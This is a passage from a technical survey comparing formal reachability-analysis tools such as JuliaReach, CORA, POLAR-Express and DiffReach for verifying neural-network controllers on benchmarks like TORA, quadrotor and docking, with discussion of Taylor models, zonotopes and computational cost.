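| Cruise control | 10⁻³ | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| TORA, ReLU | 0.03 | 3 | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 240 | 0.27 |
| TORA, other controllers | 0.02 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Unicycle | 0.1 | 3 | 3 × 1 × 7 × 1 = 21 | 0.34 |
| Single pendulum | 10⁻⁹ | 5 | 3 × 4 = 12 | 0.34 |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 10⁻⁹ | 5 | 2 × 2 × 3 × 6 = 72 | 11.5 |
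| Attitude control | 10⁻⁴ | 5 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Navigation, robust | 10⁻³ | 3 | 1 | 7.6 |

TORA with the ReLU controller is slow to verify because it needs many boxes, though each takes only a quarter of a second. The double pendulum needs fewer than a third as many boxes, but each takes about 40 times as long. Its network has 50 hidden neurons, so nearly all of this time must go into analyzing the plant. The equations of motion contain nested products and quotients of sines and cosines, and the tolerance of 10⁻⁹ requires precise steps. A better network analysis could speed up this proof only by reducing the number of boxes.

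The previous year, NNV proved the TORA requirement for the ReLU controller in 25 seconds, according to Manzanas Lopez (2025), which mentions no splitting for it. JuliaReach took 232 seconds that year. NNV also loses relations when it passes sets between its network and plant analyses, but its star sets can represent ReLU exactly. This suggests that JuliaReach's difficulty with TORA comes more from enclosing ReLU than from losing the relation between state and control input. The evidence is indirect, because the two tools also analyse the plant differently.

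On other benchmarks, JuliaReach's interface looks much better than NNV's. For TORA, NNV split the initial set into 384 boxes with the sigmoid controller and 768 with the controller that uses both ReLU and tanh, while JuliaReach doesn't need to split it for either. For the single pendulum, NNV split the initial set into 1,400 boxes and JuliaReach split it into 12. On the unicycle, NNV's enclosures were too loose for a proof.

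The unicycle benchmark includes a small disturbance of the acceleration, up to 10⁻⁴ in either direction. JuliaReach models it as an unknown constant, so its proof covers any constant disturbance in this range but not one that changes during the run.

### Where JuliaReach fails

#### Quadrotor

The tools differ most on the quadrotor. Its three position coordinates and three velocities each start anywhere between −0.4 and 0.4. JuliaReach cannot prove the requirement for this set, although simulations suggest that it holds. JuliaReach does prove it, in about ten seconds, when all six ranges are reduced to ±0.004, which is 1% of their original size.

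Splitting is impractical for a gap of this size. Reaching the smaller box size would mean dividing each of the six ranges into 100 parts, which gives 10¹² boxes. At ten seconds each, analyzing them one after another would take over 300,000 years. Somewhat larger boxes might also work, but the proof would be practical only if they were far larger.

CROWN-Reach needs 1,024 boxes, which it gets by dividing each position range into eight parts and one velocity range into two, while leaving the other two velocity ranges whole. One of its boxes has about a billion times the volume of the set that JuliaReach can handle, but the proof still takes almost an hour, compared with 33 seconds for CORA.

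#### Docking

No tool has proved the docking requirement. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the speed limit, which is a nonlinear function of the state:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n · distance, with n = 0.001027.

A second likely difficulty, based on a calculation from the benchmark's numbers, is that the spacecraft can start within 2% of its speed limit. At the nearest corner of the initial set, it is 99 metres from its target, so the limit is 0.403 metres per second. The fastest initial states already move at 0.396 metres per second.

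JuliaReach's algorithm is likely to use up this margin in the first cycle. A controller that keeps to the speed limit must not accelerate a spacecraft already close to the limit, but it may well accelerate a slower one in the same direction. Because the algorithm combines every control input with every state, its enclosure includes the case where the fastest spacecraft receives the thrust meant for a slower one. The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms, so a thrust of only 0.1 newtons along both axes for one second would push the fastest one over the limit.

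JuliaReach proves the requirement for the full range of positions if each velocity starts within ±0.14 instead of ±0.28. The highest initial speed is then 0.198, less than half the limit. CORA also fails on the original set, possibly for a different reason. Its enclosure grows explosively over the 40 cycles, while the simulated trajectories remain stable.

#### Navigation

The navigation benchmark comes closest to a controlled experiment. It has two controllers, with the same robot, obstacle, initial set and network size, and only the training differs. The first controller was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the second with an algorithm that updates the weights using whole sets of states instead of single states. This makes the second network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

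JuliaReach proves the requirement for the robust controller in 7.6 seconds but cannot prove it for the standard one. CORA and CROWN-Reach prove it for both, but the standard one takes much more computation. CORA needs 412 seconds instead of 2.3 and has to split the set repeatedly, while CROWN-Reach needs 640 boxes instead of 25. How the network was trained matters at least as much as which of the three tools is used.

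#### Cart-pole

JuliaReach has no result for the cart-pole. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof has to cover 500 control cycles. After eight seconds, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must stay within ±0.001. CROWN-Reach returns "unknown". CORA succeeds only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each of the four variables, which leaves less than 3% of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high control frequency makes the enclosures looser. This fits the calculation for the plant x′ = u, where shorter cycles made the final enclosure wider.

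### Linear polynomials and the source of the error

JuliaReach's 2026 competition settings all have `orderQ` equal to 1, as in the TORA and pendulum scripts. The Taylor model of the state is therefore linear in the symbols at each sampling time and converts exactly to a zonotope. The remainder includes the curvature and passes into the next cycle. For the unicycle's six symbols, each polynomial has seven coefficients instead of up to 8,008 at degree 10. Each step takes much less computation, but the method loses the advantage of keeping curved sets between cycles.

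On the unicycle, JuliaReach seems to lose little by using linear polynomials. In 2021, it used polynomials of order 10 and 24 boxes, while in 2026 it used linear polynomials, a far looser tolerance and 21 boxes. Each of the 21 boxes initially spans a heading range of only 0.0014, over which the cosine differs from a straight line by less than a millionth. However, the 2026 proof evaluates the final set at exactly ten seconds, instead of over the last time step as in 2021, which gives a tighter result.

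For the quadrotor, the effect is harder to judge because the initial set is wide and the equations contain many products of state variables. JuliaReach's documentation also includes a quadrotor without a neural network, whose control law is a formula inside the differential equations, so the control input stays tied to the state. That analysis also uses linear polynomials (`orderQ=1`), but it starts from ranges of ±0.1, which are 25 times as wide as those in the neural-network version. This suggests that linear polynomials can follow a quadrotor's flight from fairly wide sets, and that the trouble comes from the network analysis or the lost relation between control input and state. The comparison is only suggestive, since the control laws differ and the analysis without a network uses a tolerance of 10⁻⁷ instead of 0.1.

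Repeating the failed benchmarks with `orderQ=2` would directly test the method's ability to carry curved sets from one cycle to the next. JuliaReach's documentation page *Brusselator* uses this setting for a chemical reaction with no neural network, but Sasaki and colleagues don't report using it on the failed benchmarks. The competition results therefore show only how well the method performs with sets that are linear in the symbols.

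### Faster since 2025

JuliaReach became two to four times faster on several benchmarks between 2025 and 2026:

| Benchmark | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TORA, ReLU | 232 s | 66 s |
| Unicycle | 16.3 s | 7.1 s |
| Single pendulum | 11.1 s | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust | 2,399 s | 825 s |
| Attitude control | 5.7 s | 7.2 s |
| Navigation, robust | 5.2 s | 7.6 s |

The settings, box counts and server hardware in Manzanas Lopez are the same as those for 2026. Sasaki and colleagues credit the speedups to a refactoring of the Taylor-model libraries. The developers did this partly because changes to the Julia compiler, such as a new implementation of arrays, had slowed the old code considerably, so some of the improvement may only recover lost speed. The attitude-control and navigation runs became slower, and Sasaki and colleagues do not explain why.

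The faster code did not lead to any new proofs. It lets users analyse more boxes in the same time, but in the example x′ = u, 3.5 times as many boxes would extend the proof by only about three cycles.

### What the comparison cannot show

Running all tools on one server removes differences in hardware, but not in software. CORA is a MATLAB program and JuliaReach is written in Julia, whose compiler translates code when it first runs. JuliaReach's TORA script does a short warm-up run before timing starts, so the measured time excludes compilation. The output on the script's documentation page shows that the ReLU controller satisfies the requirement after 0.13 seconds, but by default the script analyses only two of the 20 cycles and does not split the initial set.

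Parallel computing has a larger effect. JuliaReach analyses its boxes one after another, while CROWN-Reach can spread them over many processor cores. With ideal speedup on 64 cores, JuliaReach could analyse the double pendulum's 72 boxes in two rounds, taking about 23 seconds instead of 825, and TORA's 240 boxes in four rounds, taking little more than one second. It would then be faster than CROWN-Reach on both benchmarks without any change to its algorithm. Real speedups would be smaller, but the method could clearly run faster on this server than the measured times suggest.

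The times also leave out the work of finding good settings. JuliaReach's developers choose the tolerance, orders and splits for each benchmark, and also the starting point for a refutation. CORA first searches for violations with random simulations, which makes the process more automatic. Finding suitable JuliaReach settings for a new system could take much longer than the final run.

An "unknown" result applies only to the settings that a team tried. CORA returned "unknown" on the double pendulum after 5.6 seconds, whereas JuliaReach split the set into 72 boxes and ran for 14 minutes. CORA might also succeed with splitting and a longer run.

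The tools differ in several components at once. CROWN-Reach needs 12 boxes for TORA where JuliaReach needs 240, but the two tools enclose the network differently, and CROWN-Reach also keeps the relation between state and control input. One cannot tell from the box counts how much each difference contributes. That would require changing a single component, for example by giving JuliaReach a tighter network analysis while keeping its conversions, plant settings and boxes the same. The competition includes no such experiment.

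## What does it cost to carry Taylor models through the whole network?

A tool can avoid both conversions by computing a Taylor model for every neuron in the same symbols as the state. The network's output is then a polynomial in those symbols plus a remainder, so the tool keeps the relation between the control input and the state. In the earlier example with x′ = u and u = −0.5x, keeping this relation, which Algorithm 1 loses, gives the exact state 0.5a after one cycle.

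*Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues) carries Taylor models through the whole network for sigmoid and tanh activations. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) extended this approach to ReLU, and *POLAR-Express* (Wang and colleagues) is a faster successor.

### From one layer to the next

A layer's weights and bias only scale the incoming polynomials, add them up and shift the result by a constant, which is exact apart from the remainders. The tool then bounds each neuron's input range and replaces the activation function over that range with a polynomial and an error bound. It substitutes the neuron's Taylor model into this polynomial. Substitution raises the degree, so the tool drops all terms above a chosen order k and adds their range to the remainder.

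For ReLU, POLAR uses a Bernstein polynomial B of degree k, which is computed only from the function's values at k + 1 equally spaced points, so the function doesn't have to be smooth. If the input range contains zero, B never lies below ReLU. Wang and colleagues prove that the gap is largest at zero, where ReLU has its kink and the gap equals B(0). Lowering B by B(0)/2 therefore gives a Taylor model with remainder ±B(0)/2.

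At order 1, B is the chord between the endpoints, and the result is DeepZ's strip. For the earlier example's inputs, between −1.3 and 2.3, the error is ±0.415 at order 1, ±0.265 at order 2, ±0.192 at order 3 and ±0.184 at order 4. Order 3 more than halves the zonotope's error at this neuron, and order 4 reduces it only slightly further.

For sigmoid and tanh, a higher order can make a Taylor expansion worse. Tanh is smooth on the real line but has poles at ±iπ/2 in the complex plane, so its expansion around m converges only up to a distance of √(m² + π²/4). For example, the range from −1.3 to 2.3 extends 1.8 to each side of its midpoint, 0.5, but the expansion around that point converges only up to a distance of 1.65. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, prove the general limit and show that Chebyshev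 polynomials fitted to the whole range avoid it. With degree-4 polynomials, switching from Taylor to Chebyshev let them certify initial sets 1.25 to 1.67 times as wide for TORA with sigmoid and tanh controllers, but only 1.05 times as wide for cruise control. They used polynomial zonotopes and a discrete-time plant, so the gain in a Taylor-model tool could differ.

POLAR-Express can also use Bernstein polynomials for smooth activations. It tries both kinds of polynomial and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder after substitution, so it performs substitution, the most computationally intensive step, twice. Comparing the approximation errors beforehand would not be enough, because substitution multiplies the input's remainder by the polynomial's coefficients. A slightly less accurate but flatter polynomial can therefore leave a smaller remainder.

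### Counting the multiplications

A polynomial of order k in n symbols has up to C(n + k, k) coefficients, the number of ways to choose k items from n + k. To multiply two such polynomials, a tool multiplies only the pairs of terms whose degrees add up to at most k. There are up to C(2n + k, k) such pairs, as many as the coefficients of a polynomial of order k in 2n symbols.

| State variables | Coefficients, order 2 | Coefficients, order 3 | Coefficients, order 4 | Multiplications per product, order 3 |
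|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 35 |
| 4 | 15 | 35 | 70 | 165 |
| 6 | 28 | 84 | 210 | 455 |
| 12 | 91 | 455 | 1,820 | 2,925 |

The last column leaves out the terms the tool cuts off. With 12 state variables, a full product has 455² = 207,025 pairs of terms, of which 204,100 have too high a degree. The tool only needs a bound on the sum of these, so it does not have to compute them one by one. If all symbols lie between −1 and 1, it can add up the absolute values of the coefficients for each degree and multiply the few resulting sums.

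For a single activation, substituting a Taylor model into a cubic takes two such products and one scaling, or about 6,300 multiplications with 12 state variables. A zonotope needs only one scaling of its generators and one new symbol.

It is smaller for the network as a whole, because multiplying by the weights takes most of the computation. Consider a controller with 12 inputs and three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons. Between two hidden layers there are 4,096 weights, and each multiplies 455 coefficients, for a total of 1.9 million multiplications. The 64 activations add 0.4 million.

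DeepZ starts with the 24 generators of the structured zonotope and adds 64 in every layer, so the second weight matrix multiplies 88 generators and the third multiplies 152. Over all three hidden layers, order-3 Taylor models take about 5.3 million multiplications, while the zonotope takes about 1.0 million.

For plants with few state variables, Taylor models can take fewer multiplications than zonotopes, because the polynomials keep the same maximum size in every layer while the zonotope grows. With two state variables, for example, an order-3 polynomial has 10 coefficients, but the zonotope has 24 generators after a first layer of 20 sigmoid neurons.

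These counts understate the running time. Five million multiplications take a few milliseconds on a modern processor, but POLAR-Express on a single thread took 809 seconds to pass Taylor models through a network of this size during one quadrotor analysis. Most of that time must have gone into other work, such as bounding ranges, trying two approximations per neuron and managing lists of terms.

Shen and Chou (2026) point out in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that such variable-length polynomials also run poorly on graphics processors, which work best on arrays of fixed shape. They call higher-order Taylor models computationally prohibitive for large networks, but they don't time their own tool against POLAR-Express.

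Wider networks also take longer to verify. Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig 2.0 on an underpowered car that has to climb a hill, first with 16 neurons in each of the controller's two hidden layers and then with 200. On one processor core, the verification time rose from 52 to 4,311 seconds. Neurons in the same layer don't depend on each other, so the tool can process them in parallel, but verifying the larger network still took 1,241 seconds on 40 cores.

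### Why the remainder still wraps

The polynomial part of a Taylor model records how neurons depend on shared symbols, but the remainder is only a box, and multiplication enlarges it. If the polynomial p ranges from −1 to 1 and the remainder is ±0.1, squaring the Taylor model gives p² plus a remainder of up to 2 · 1 · 0.1 + 0.1² = 0.21.

The weights cause the wrapping effect. Suppose two neurons each have a remainder of ±0.1 and the next layer computes their sum and their difference. Both results have a remainder of ±0.2. If another layer does the same, interval arithmetic gives ±0.4. But adding the sum and the difference of two numbers gives twice the first number, so the true error is ±0.2. After four such layers, the computed remainder is ±1.6, while the true error is ±0.4.

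Huang and colleagues reduce this effect with symbolic remainders. The tool stores the original box and the weight matrix and postpones multiplying them. At the next layer, it multiplies the two matrices instead of enlarging the box twice. In the example, their product is twice the identity matrix, so applying it to the original box gives the exact ±0.2.

A real network has an activation function between the two matrices. The method includes the linear part of the activation polynomial in the stored matrix, but it must still bound the nonlinear part with intervals. It therefore removes only the wrapping from linear operations.

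Every layer also adds a new box with its own error, and every later layer updates the matrix stored for that box. The i-th layer updates i − 1 stored matrices, which adds up to L(L − 1)/2 matrix products for L layers. The work grows quadratically with the number of layers, whereas it grows linearly in plain propagation. Four layers need 6 products and ten layers need 45. With 64 neurons per layer, one product takes about 262,000 multiplications, so the 6 products for four layers add at most 1.6 million to the 5.3 million for the polynomials. Controllers usually have few layers, so symbolic remainders are practical for them.

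Verisig 2.0 uses two other techniques, which Ivanov and colleagues adapted from the analysis of differential equations. The first, preconditioning, rotates the coordinates in each layer to align them with the linear part of the Taylor model. Interval bounds are tighter in these coordinates, so the remainder grows more slowly. The second, shrink wrapping, moves a large remainder into the polynomial. The library behind JuliaReach's plant analysis can also do this.

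On a system with three state variables and 300 sigmoid neurons, Verisig 2.0 took 51 seconds on 40 cores, while the older Verisig took 1,063 seconds on one. The advertised 21-fold speedup comes from this comparison. On a single core, Verisig 2.0 took 196 seconds, so the change in method accounts for a factor of about five.

#### From one cycle to the next

At the end of the network, POLAR-Express turns the symbolic remainders into an ordinary interval. The control input's polynomial still depends on the state, but its remainder does not. In basic Taylor-model arithmetic, the remainder therefore grows from cycle to cycle the same way the whole set does in Algorithm 1.

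In the example with x′ = u and u = −0.5x, the polynomial part correctly halves in every cycle. But if the network analysis adds an error of ±0.001 per cycle, the remainder grows as such errors do in Algorithm 1 and reaches ±6.6 after twenty cycles. Carrying Taylor models through the network therefore only delays the growth.

Shrink wrapping at the start of every cycle can stop it in this example, because the next control input then also depends on the former remainder.

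In several dimensions, Verisig 2.0 shrink-wraps the state set by replacing it with an axis-aligned box and giving each side a new symbol. The next control input will again depend on the state, but the relations among the state variables, which Algorithm 1 would preserve, are lost. Verisig 2.0 therefore shrink-wraps only if the remainder exceeds both 10⁻⁶ and 1% of the set's range.

### The POLAR-Express comparison

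In 2023, Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express with six other approaches, including JuliaReach, on a computer with a six-core 2.2 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory. Benchmarks 1 to 6 are small systems with two to four state variables and four controllers each, and most of the other benchmarks are larger. They tuned every tool's settings for each problem to try to get enclosures of similar size, then compared the running times.

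The table shows selected results. For POLAR-Express, it gives the seconds spent on the network and on the plant, with 12 threads.

| Problem | Hidden layers | POLAR-Express | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | 2 × 20, sigmoid | proved, 0.77 + 0.09 | proved, 16.9 |
| Benchmark 2 | 2 × 20, sigmoid | proved, 0.37 + 0.17 | unknown, 18.9 |
| Benchmark 3 | 2 × 20, sigmoid | proved, 3.3 + 0.8 | proved, 17.5 |
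| Benchmark 5 | 3 × 100, ReLU | proved, 2.4 + 0.02 | unknown, 18.6 |
| Benchmark 6 (TORA) | 3 × 20, sigmoid | proved, 0.47 + 0.05 | proved, 19.5 |
| Cruise control (ACC) | 3 × 20, tanh | proved, 2.6 + 0.15 | unknown, 29.9 |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 × 64, tanh | proved, 15.8 + 29.7 | proved, 37.3 |
| Attitude control | 3 × 64, sigmoid | proved, 8.0 + 0.6 | proved, 19.9 |
| Quadrotor (QUAD20) | 3 × 64, sigmoid | proved, 317 + 213 | unknown, 60.6 |

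Wang and colleagues ran POLAR-Express and JuliaReach on 28 combinations of system and controller. POLAR-Express proved or disproved the requirement in all 28, and JuliaReach did so in 18. JuliaReach was inconclusive on all four controllers of Benchmark 2, all four of Benchmark 5, the cruise control and QUAD20, where its enclosure grew explosively after 25 control cycles.

Wang and colleagues took their cruise-control requirement from earlier work by Ivanov's group, and it differs from the 2026 competition's requirement, which JuliaReach proves in half a second. In the version that Ivanov and colleagues tested, the speed of the following car has to end in a range only 0.14 metres per second wide, which leaves little room for surplus.

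On the docking problem, by contrast, JuliaReach succeeds in Wang and colleagues' experiments but failed in the competition. They started the spacecraft with a fixed velocity, at most 72% of its speed limit. In the competition, the initial velocity is uncertain and can be within 2% of the limit.

#### How far to trust the numbers

Wang and colleagues knew their own tool better than the others they tested. They report the best JuliaReach settings they could find, but they don't mention splitting the initial set, which JuliaReach's developers often do. JuliaReach might therefore still prove a property marked "unknown" in the table if the initial set were split into more boxes. For QUAD20, though, the "unknown" is consistent with JuliaReach's failure on the competition's quadrotor.

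The times are less reliable than the verdicts. JuliaReach took between 16.6 and 20.4 seconds on each of Benchmarks 1 to 6, regardless of the plant and the network, which suggests a large fixed overhead. Wang and colleagues timed JuliaReach's first run, without the usual warm-up, to treat all tools alike. They found that memory allocation took the largest share of that time.

The TORA times give an idea of the size of this effect. In the 2026 competition, JuliaReach took 0.15 seconds for a TORA problem with a sigmoid network of the same size, compared with 19.5 seconds here. The faster server and the newer Taylor-model libraries explain part of the difference, but hardly a factor of 130. The first-run time is the relevant one for someone who runs a single analysis, but it is a poor measure of how long it takes to convert between Taylor models and zonotopes.

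No newer comparison under equal conditions seems to exist. Neither POLAR-Express nor Verisig 2.0 took part in the 2026 competition, and Shen and Chou compared their tool only with CROWN and immrax.

### One expensive run or many cheap ones

If one run with Taylor models throughout takes as much computation as c runs of Algorithm 1, it takes less computation overall when Algorithm 1 needs more than c boxes. The multiplication counts for the 12-input network gave a c of about five. Halving the ranges of three state variables already produces eight boxes.

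On QUAD20, the clearest case, POLAR-Express took 530 seconds with 12 threads, or 1,007 seconds with one. In 1,007 seconds, JuliaReach could analyze about 100 boxes at ten seconds each, the time it took on the reduced quadrotor problem in the 2026 competition. Halving each of the six uncertain ranges would produce 64 boxes, and cutting each into three would produce 729. Either way, the boxes would be far wider than the 1% of the original width at which JuliaReach succeeded.

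TORA with the 300-neuron ReLU controller might be another case. JuliaReach proves it in 66 seconds with 240 boxes. POLAR-Express has no published result for this problem, but it analysed Benchmark 5, whose ReLU network has the same hidden layers, for ten cycles in 1.8 seconds on one thread. TORA has one more state variable and twice as many cycles. If the time grows with the number of coefficients and multiplications, one run would take about seven seconds. POLAR-Express could then split the initial set into nine boxes and still finish sooner than JuliaReach. This estimate ignores the difference in hardware and the extra work for unstable neurons, which are more common when the initial set is wide.

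When Algorithm 1 needs no splitting, it usually needs less computation. On the attitude control problem, POLAR-Express took 10.6 seconds with one thread. JuliaReach took 19.9 seconds, but if its fixed overhead was about 16 seconds, the analysis itself took about four. On the docking problem, subtracting the same overhead leaves about 21 seconds for JuliaReach, compared with 55 for POLAR-Express on one thread. Docking was the only problem settled by both tools on which JuliaReach was faster even with the overhead included.

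The higher powers in the polynomials may matter less in these proofs than the shared symbols do. *RINO*, by Goubault and Putot, describes a tool that uses zonotopes for both the plant and the network, which keeps the control input tied to the state without higher powers. On small initial sets, its final enclosures were mostly about as wide as those of Verisig 2.0, and it ran 39 to 501 times faster.

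Polynomial methods can still be fast. Wang and colleagues measured 10.1 seconds for RINO on the cruise control, 2.8 seconds for POLAR-Express and 1,980 seconds for Verisig 2.0. POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 both carry Taylor models through the network, so most of the 700-fold difference between them must come from how they do it.

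## Can one representation serve both plant and network?

Algorithm 1 loses the link between state and control when it gives the network's output new symbols. A tool that writes the plant's state and the network's output in the same kind of expression can keep the old symbols. Several methods do this, and most use expressions far smaller than a high-order polynomial for every neuron. They differ in how much of the set keeps its symbols from one control cycle to the next, and in whether their expressions can describe a curved set.

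### Symbols that keep their names

The smallest change to the zonotope is to give each generator an identifier for the symbol that scales it, as in the symbolic zonotopes that Trapiello and colleagues use. When a tool adds two symbolic zonotopes, it adds the coefficients of any symbol they share. Subtracting a symbol from itself then gives zero, whereas subtracting the interval [−1, 1] from itself gives [−2, 2].

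For the plant x′ = u with u = −0.5x and a cycle of one time unit, the state starts as x = a and the network analysis returns u = −0.5a. With labelled symbols, the state is a − 0.5a = 0.5a after one cycle, 0.25a after two, and 0.00098a after ten. This is the true set, whereas Algorithm 1 gave a half-width of 57.7 after ten cycles. The result for the cart from the earlier example is also exact. Its control input is u = −0.5a − b, so after one cycle p = 0.75a + 0.5b and v = −0.5a, which have the true half-widths of 1.25 and 0.5.

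Labels also help with errors. Suppose the network analysis adds an error of up to 0.001 each cycle. A symbolic zonotope represents one such error as 0.001e₁, so the next control input contains −0.0005e₁, which cancels half of it. If the tool stored the error in a box instead, errors would grow as they do in Algorithm 1. The table shows half-widths after ten cycles.

| Method | From the initial set | From the added errors | Total |
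|---|---|---|---|
| All symbols labelled | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Initial symbols labelled, errors in a box | 0.001 | 0.113 | 0.114 |
| Algorithm 1 | 57.7 | 0.113 | 57.8 |

For a nonlinear plant, the tool replaces each nonlinear function with a line and a new error symbol, much as DeepZ does for neurons. Trapiello and colleagues work through the system x⁺ = sin(x) − u + 0.1w, where x⁺ is the next state and w a disturbance between −1 and 1. The state starts as 0.5 + 0.5s₁. Over this range the sine becomes 0.45 + 0.42s₁ + 0.03s₄, and the network's output is 0.1 + 0.2s₁ − 0.1s₂. The next state is therefore

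0.35 + 0.22s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.03s₄ + 0.1s₅,

with s₅ for the disturbance. Its half-width is 0.45. If s₁ had different names in the state and the control input, the two coefficients 0.42 and 0.2 would add instead of partly cancelling, and the half-width would be 0.85.

The drawback is that every unstable neuron, nonlinear term and disturbance adds a symbol. The tool therefore reduces the state to at most q symbols after each step, with q = 200 in all the published tests. Reduction does less harm here than at the interface of Algorithm 1 because it replaces the least important symbols with new ones that also have labels. The network receives the state only after reduction, so the next control input still responds to the whole set. Reduction still loses part of the relation among the state variables and part of the relation to the initial state.

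Labels also keep short time steps from widening the bounds when an input is held over several steps. Trapiello and colleagues give an example with two steps, x(1) = −x(0) + u and x(2) = −x(1) + u. The input cancels, so x(2) equals x(0). If x(0) and u both lie between −1 and 1, labelled symbols give [−1, 1] for x(2), while ordinary set arithmetic gives [−3, 3].

#### What the benchmarks add

The results are for versions of the 2021 competition problems that replace the differential equations with short Euler steps, each of which moves the state along its current rate of change for a fixed time. For TORA with the 300-neuron ReLU controller, Trapiello and colleagues computed 20,000 steps of 0.001 seconds each in 1.5 seconds on a laptop. They proved the requirement without splitting the initial set, which JuliaReach splits into 240 boxes.

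This comparison may help explain why JuliaReach has difficulty with TORA. The symbolic method encloses ReLU in the same strip as DeepZ, with the same slope and error, so that strip alone does not force a tool to split. NNV, which can represent ReLU exactly but loses relations at its interface, also handled TORA without any reported splitting. Together, these results suggest that a tool can either approximate ReLU or lose relations at the interface without having to split on this benchmark, but cannot do both. The evidence would be stronger if the symbolic method had analysed the differential equations themselves.

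On the unicycle, the symbolic method again needs no splitting and takes 21 seconds with steps of 0.001 seconds. Unlike JuliaReach's proof, its proof covers disturbances that vary from step to step, because it gives the disturbance a new symbol at every step.

In a single run on one double-pendulum problem, error accumulated until the tool could neither prove nor refute the requirement. The automatic splitting procedure solved the problem with 20 pieces in 5.1 seconds, though in this case it used Euler steps as long as the 0.05-second control cycle.

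Such coarse steps can change the verification result. With steps of one second, the TORA model is unstable and violates its requirement after three seconds, although the requirement holds with steps of 0.01 or 0.001 seconds. Proving that an Euler model meets a requirement therefore does not by itself prove that the plant does.

### Bounding the whole network at once

DeepZ chooses the strip for a neuron without accounting for how later layers use that neuron. CROWN avoids this by working backwards from the output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how CROWN computes affine lower and upper bounds, in terms of the input, for any function built from simple operations. For each nonlinear operation, it finds a line above and a line below that are valid over the operation's input range. It then writes the output in terms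 of the last layer's neurons, replaces each neuron with whichever line gives a valid bound, and repeats this layer by layer until only the input remains. The extreme values of an affine function over a box of inputs are easy to compute, because each input takes its lower or upper limit depending on the sign of its coefficient.

The two-neuron layer from the DeepZ example shows the benefit. An upper bound on h₁ − h₂ needs a line above h₁ and a line below h₂. The line above ReLU is the chord, as in DeepZ, but the line below may have any slope between 0 and 1. With slope 0 for h₂, the upper bound is 2.30, which is exact. For the lower bound, slope 0.156 for h₁ gives −2.36. The true range is −2.28 to 2.30, and DeepZ gives −2.71 to 2.61. A poor choice of slope loosens the bounds, and slope 1 for h₂ would raise the upper bound to 3.02, so the variant α-CROWN optimises the slopes.

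#### DiffReach

Shen and Chou built CROWN into a reachability tool called DiffReach. It represents the plant's state by a linear Taylor model

c + Az + I,

where c is a constant vector, z contains the symbols, A holds their coefficients and I is a box. At a fixed time this is a structured zonotope: A corresponds to M, and the half-widths of I form the diagonal of D. The set has the same shape as the ones that Algorithm 1 passes to the network. The difference is that z keeps its meaning when the set passes through the network, so the control input comes back in the symbols of the state.

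CROWN takes a box of inputs, but the state set is usually slanted. DiffReach therefore writes the network's input as c + Az + r, with r anywhere in the box I, and adds this formula to the network as an extra first layer. The extended network's inputs, z and r, range over a box, so CROWN can bound the network's output without first enclosing the slanted set in an axis-aligned box.

The output needs care as well, because a Taylor model has only one linear part and CROWN normally returns two affine bounds with different slopes. DiffReach forces both bounds to share a slope. The network's output then lies between

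Pz + Qr + b₁ and Pz + Qr + b₂.

The term Pz becomes the polynomial of the new Taylor model. Its remainder has to cover both the range of Qr and the gap between b₁ and b₂. For h₁ − h₂, with the slope of DeepZ's strip at both neurons, the result is approximately

0.007 − 0.386a − 1.006b + [−1.32, 1.21].

The symbols a and b survive, while the octagon's box symbols r and s disappear into the remainder.

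This Taylor model ranges from −2.71 to 2.61, the same range as DeepZ's zonotope. The tighter bounds in the previous calculation required different slopes above and below a neuron, but here the upper and lower bounds on each ReLU share a slope. Shen and Chou prefer CROWN because passing linear Taylor models forward accumulates error from layer to layer. That is a good reason to avoid a forward pass that boxes its remainder in every layer, but DeepZ instead gives each error its own symbol. For ReLU networks, DiffReach's advantage over Algorithm 1 should therefore come mainly from keeping the link between state and control, and much less from enclosing the network more tightly.

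In the example x′ = u, DiffReach's Taylor model of the control input is −0.5a, so the state correctly contracts to 0.5a. But DiffReach does not record how the control input's remainder relates to the state's remainder, so errors can grow as in the middle row of the table above. The plant analysis counteracts some of this growth by describing the set with new symbols at each integration step and tracking a short history of remainders symbolically.

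#### What DiffReach gains and where it fails

The linear form keeps the computation small and regular. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, A has 156 coefficients, counting time as one of the entries of z. A full quadratic part would add 1,092 more. DiffReach offers a smaller extension that adds products of time with the entries of z, which takes another 156 coefficients. These terms describe how the linear relation changes during a step, but they contain no product of two state symbols, so the set's curvature still goes into the remainder. JuliaReach's competition settings have the same limitation.

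The fixed size also lets a graphics processor analyse many sets at once. In one of Shen and Chou's tests, splitting the initial set into eight pieces reduced the enclosure's volume from 92 to 28 and raised the running time only from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables in total, 100 steps took 0.2 seconds. In the position coordinates, the enclosure was on average 1.37 times as wide as the region covered by 100,000 simulations.

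Other systems are harder, such as a robot arm with ten joints. The enclosure of the arm's tip was 0.84 by 1.23 units, compared with 0.48 by 0.63 for the simulations. Even using 512 pieces only reduced the enclosure to 0.74 by 0.90.

Long horizons remain a problem, so retaining the link between state and control evidently does not stop every kind of growth in the enclosure. For a quadrotor with a neural controller, the enclosure had 1.9 times the sampled volume over the original horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. The second figure understates the growth because it excludes the 42% of runs whose enclosure became infinite. Splitting the three orientation angles into eight pieces lowered this share to 24% and the ratio to 6.2.

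On a quadrotor, immrax was slightly faster than DiffReach but returned infinite enclosures in up to 95% of runs. Taylor models therefore worked better than interval propagation on that system. DiffReach's gain over Algorithm 1 is unknown, because no published test compares DiffReach with JuliaReach.

### What CROWN-Reach passes between its tools

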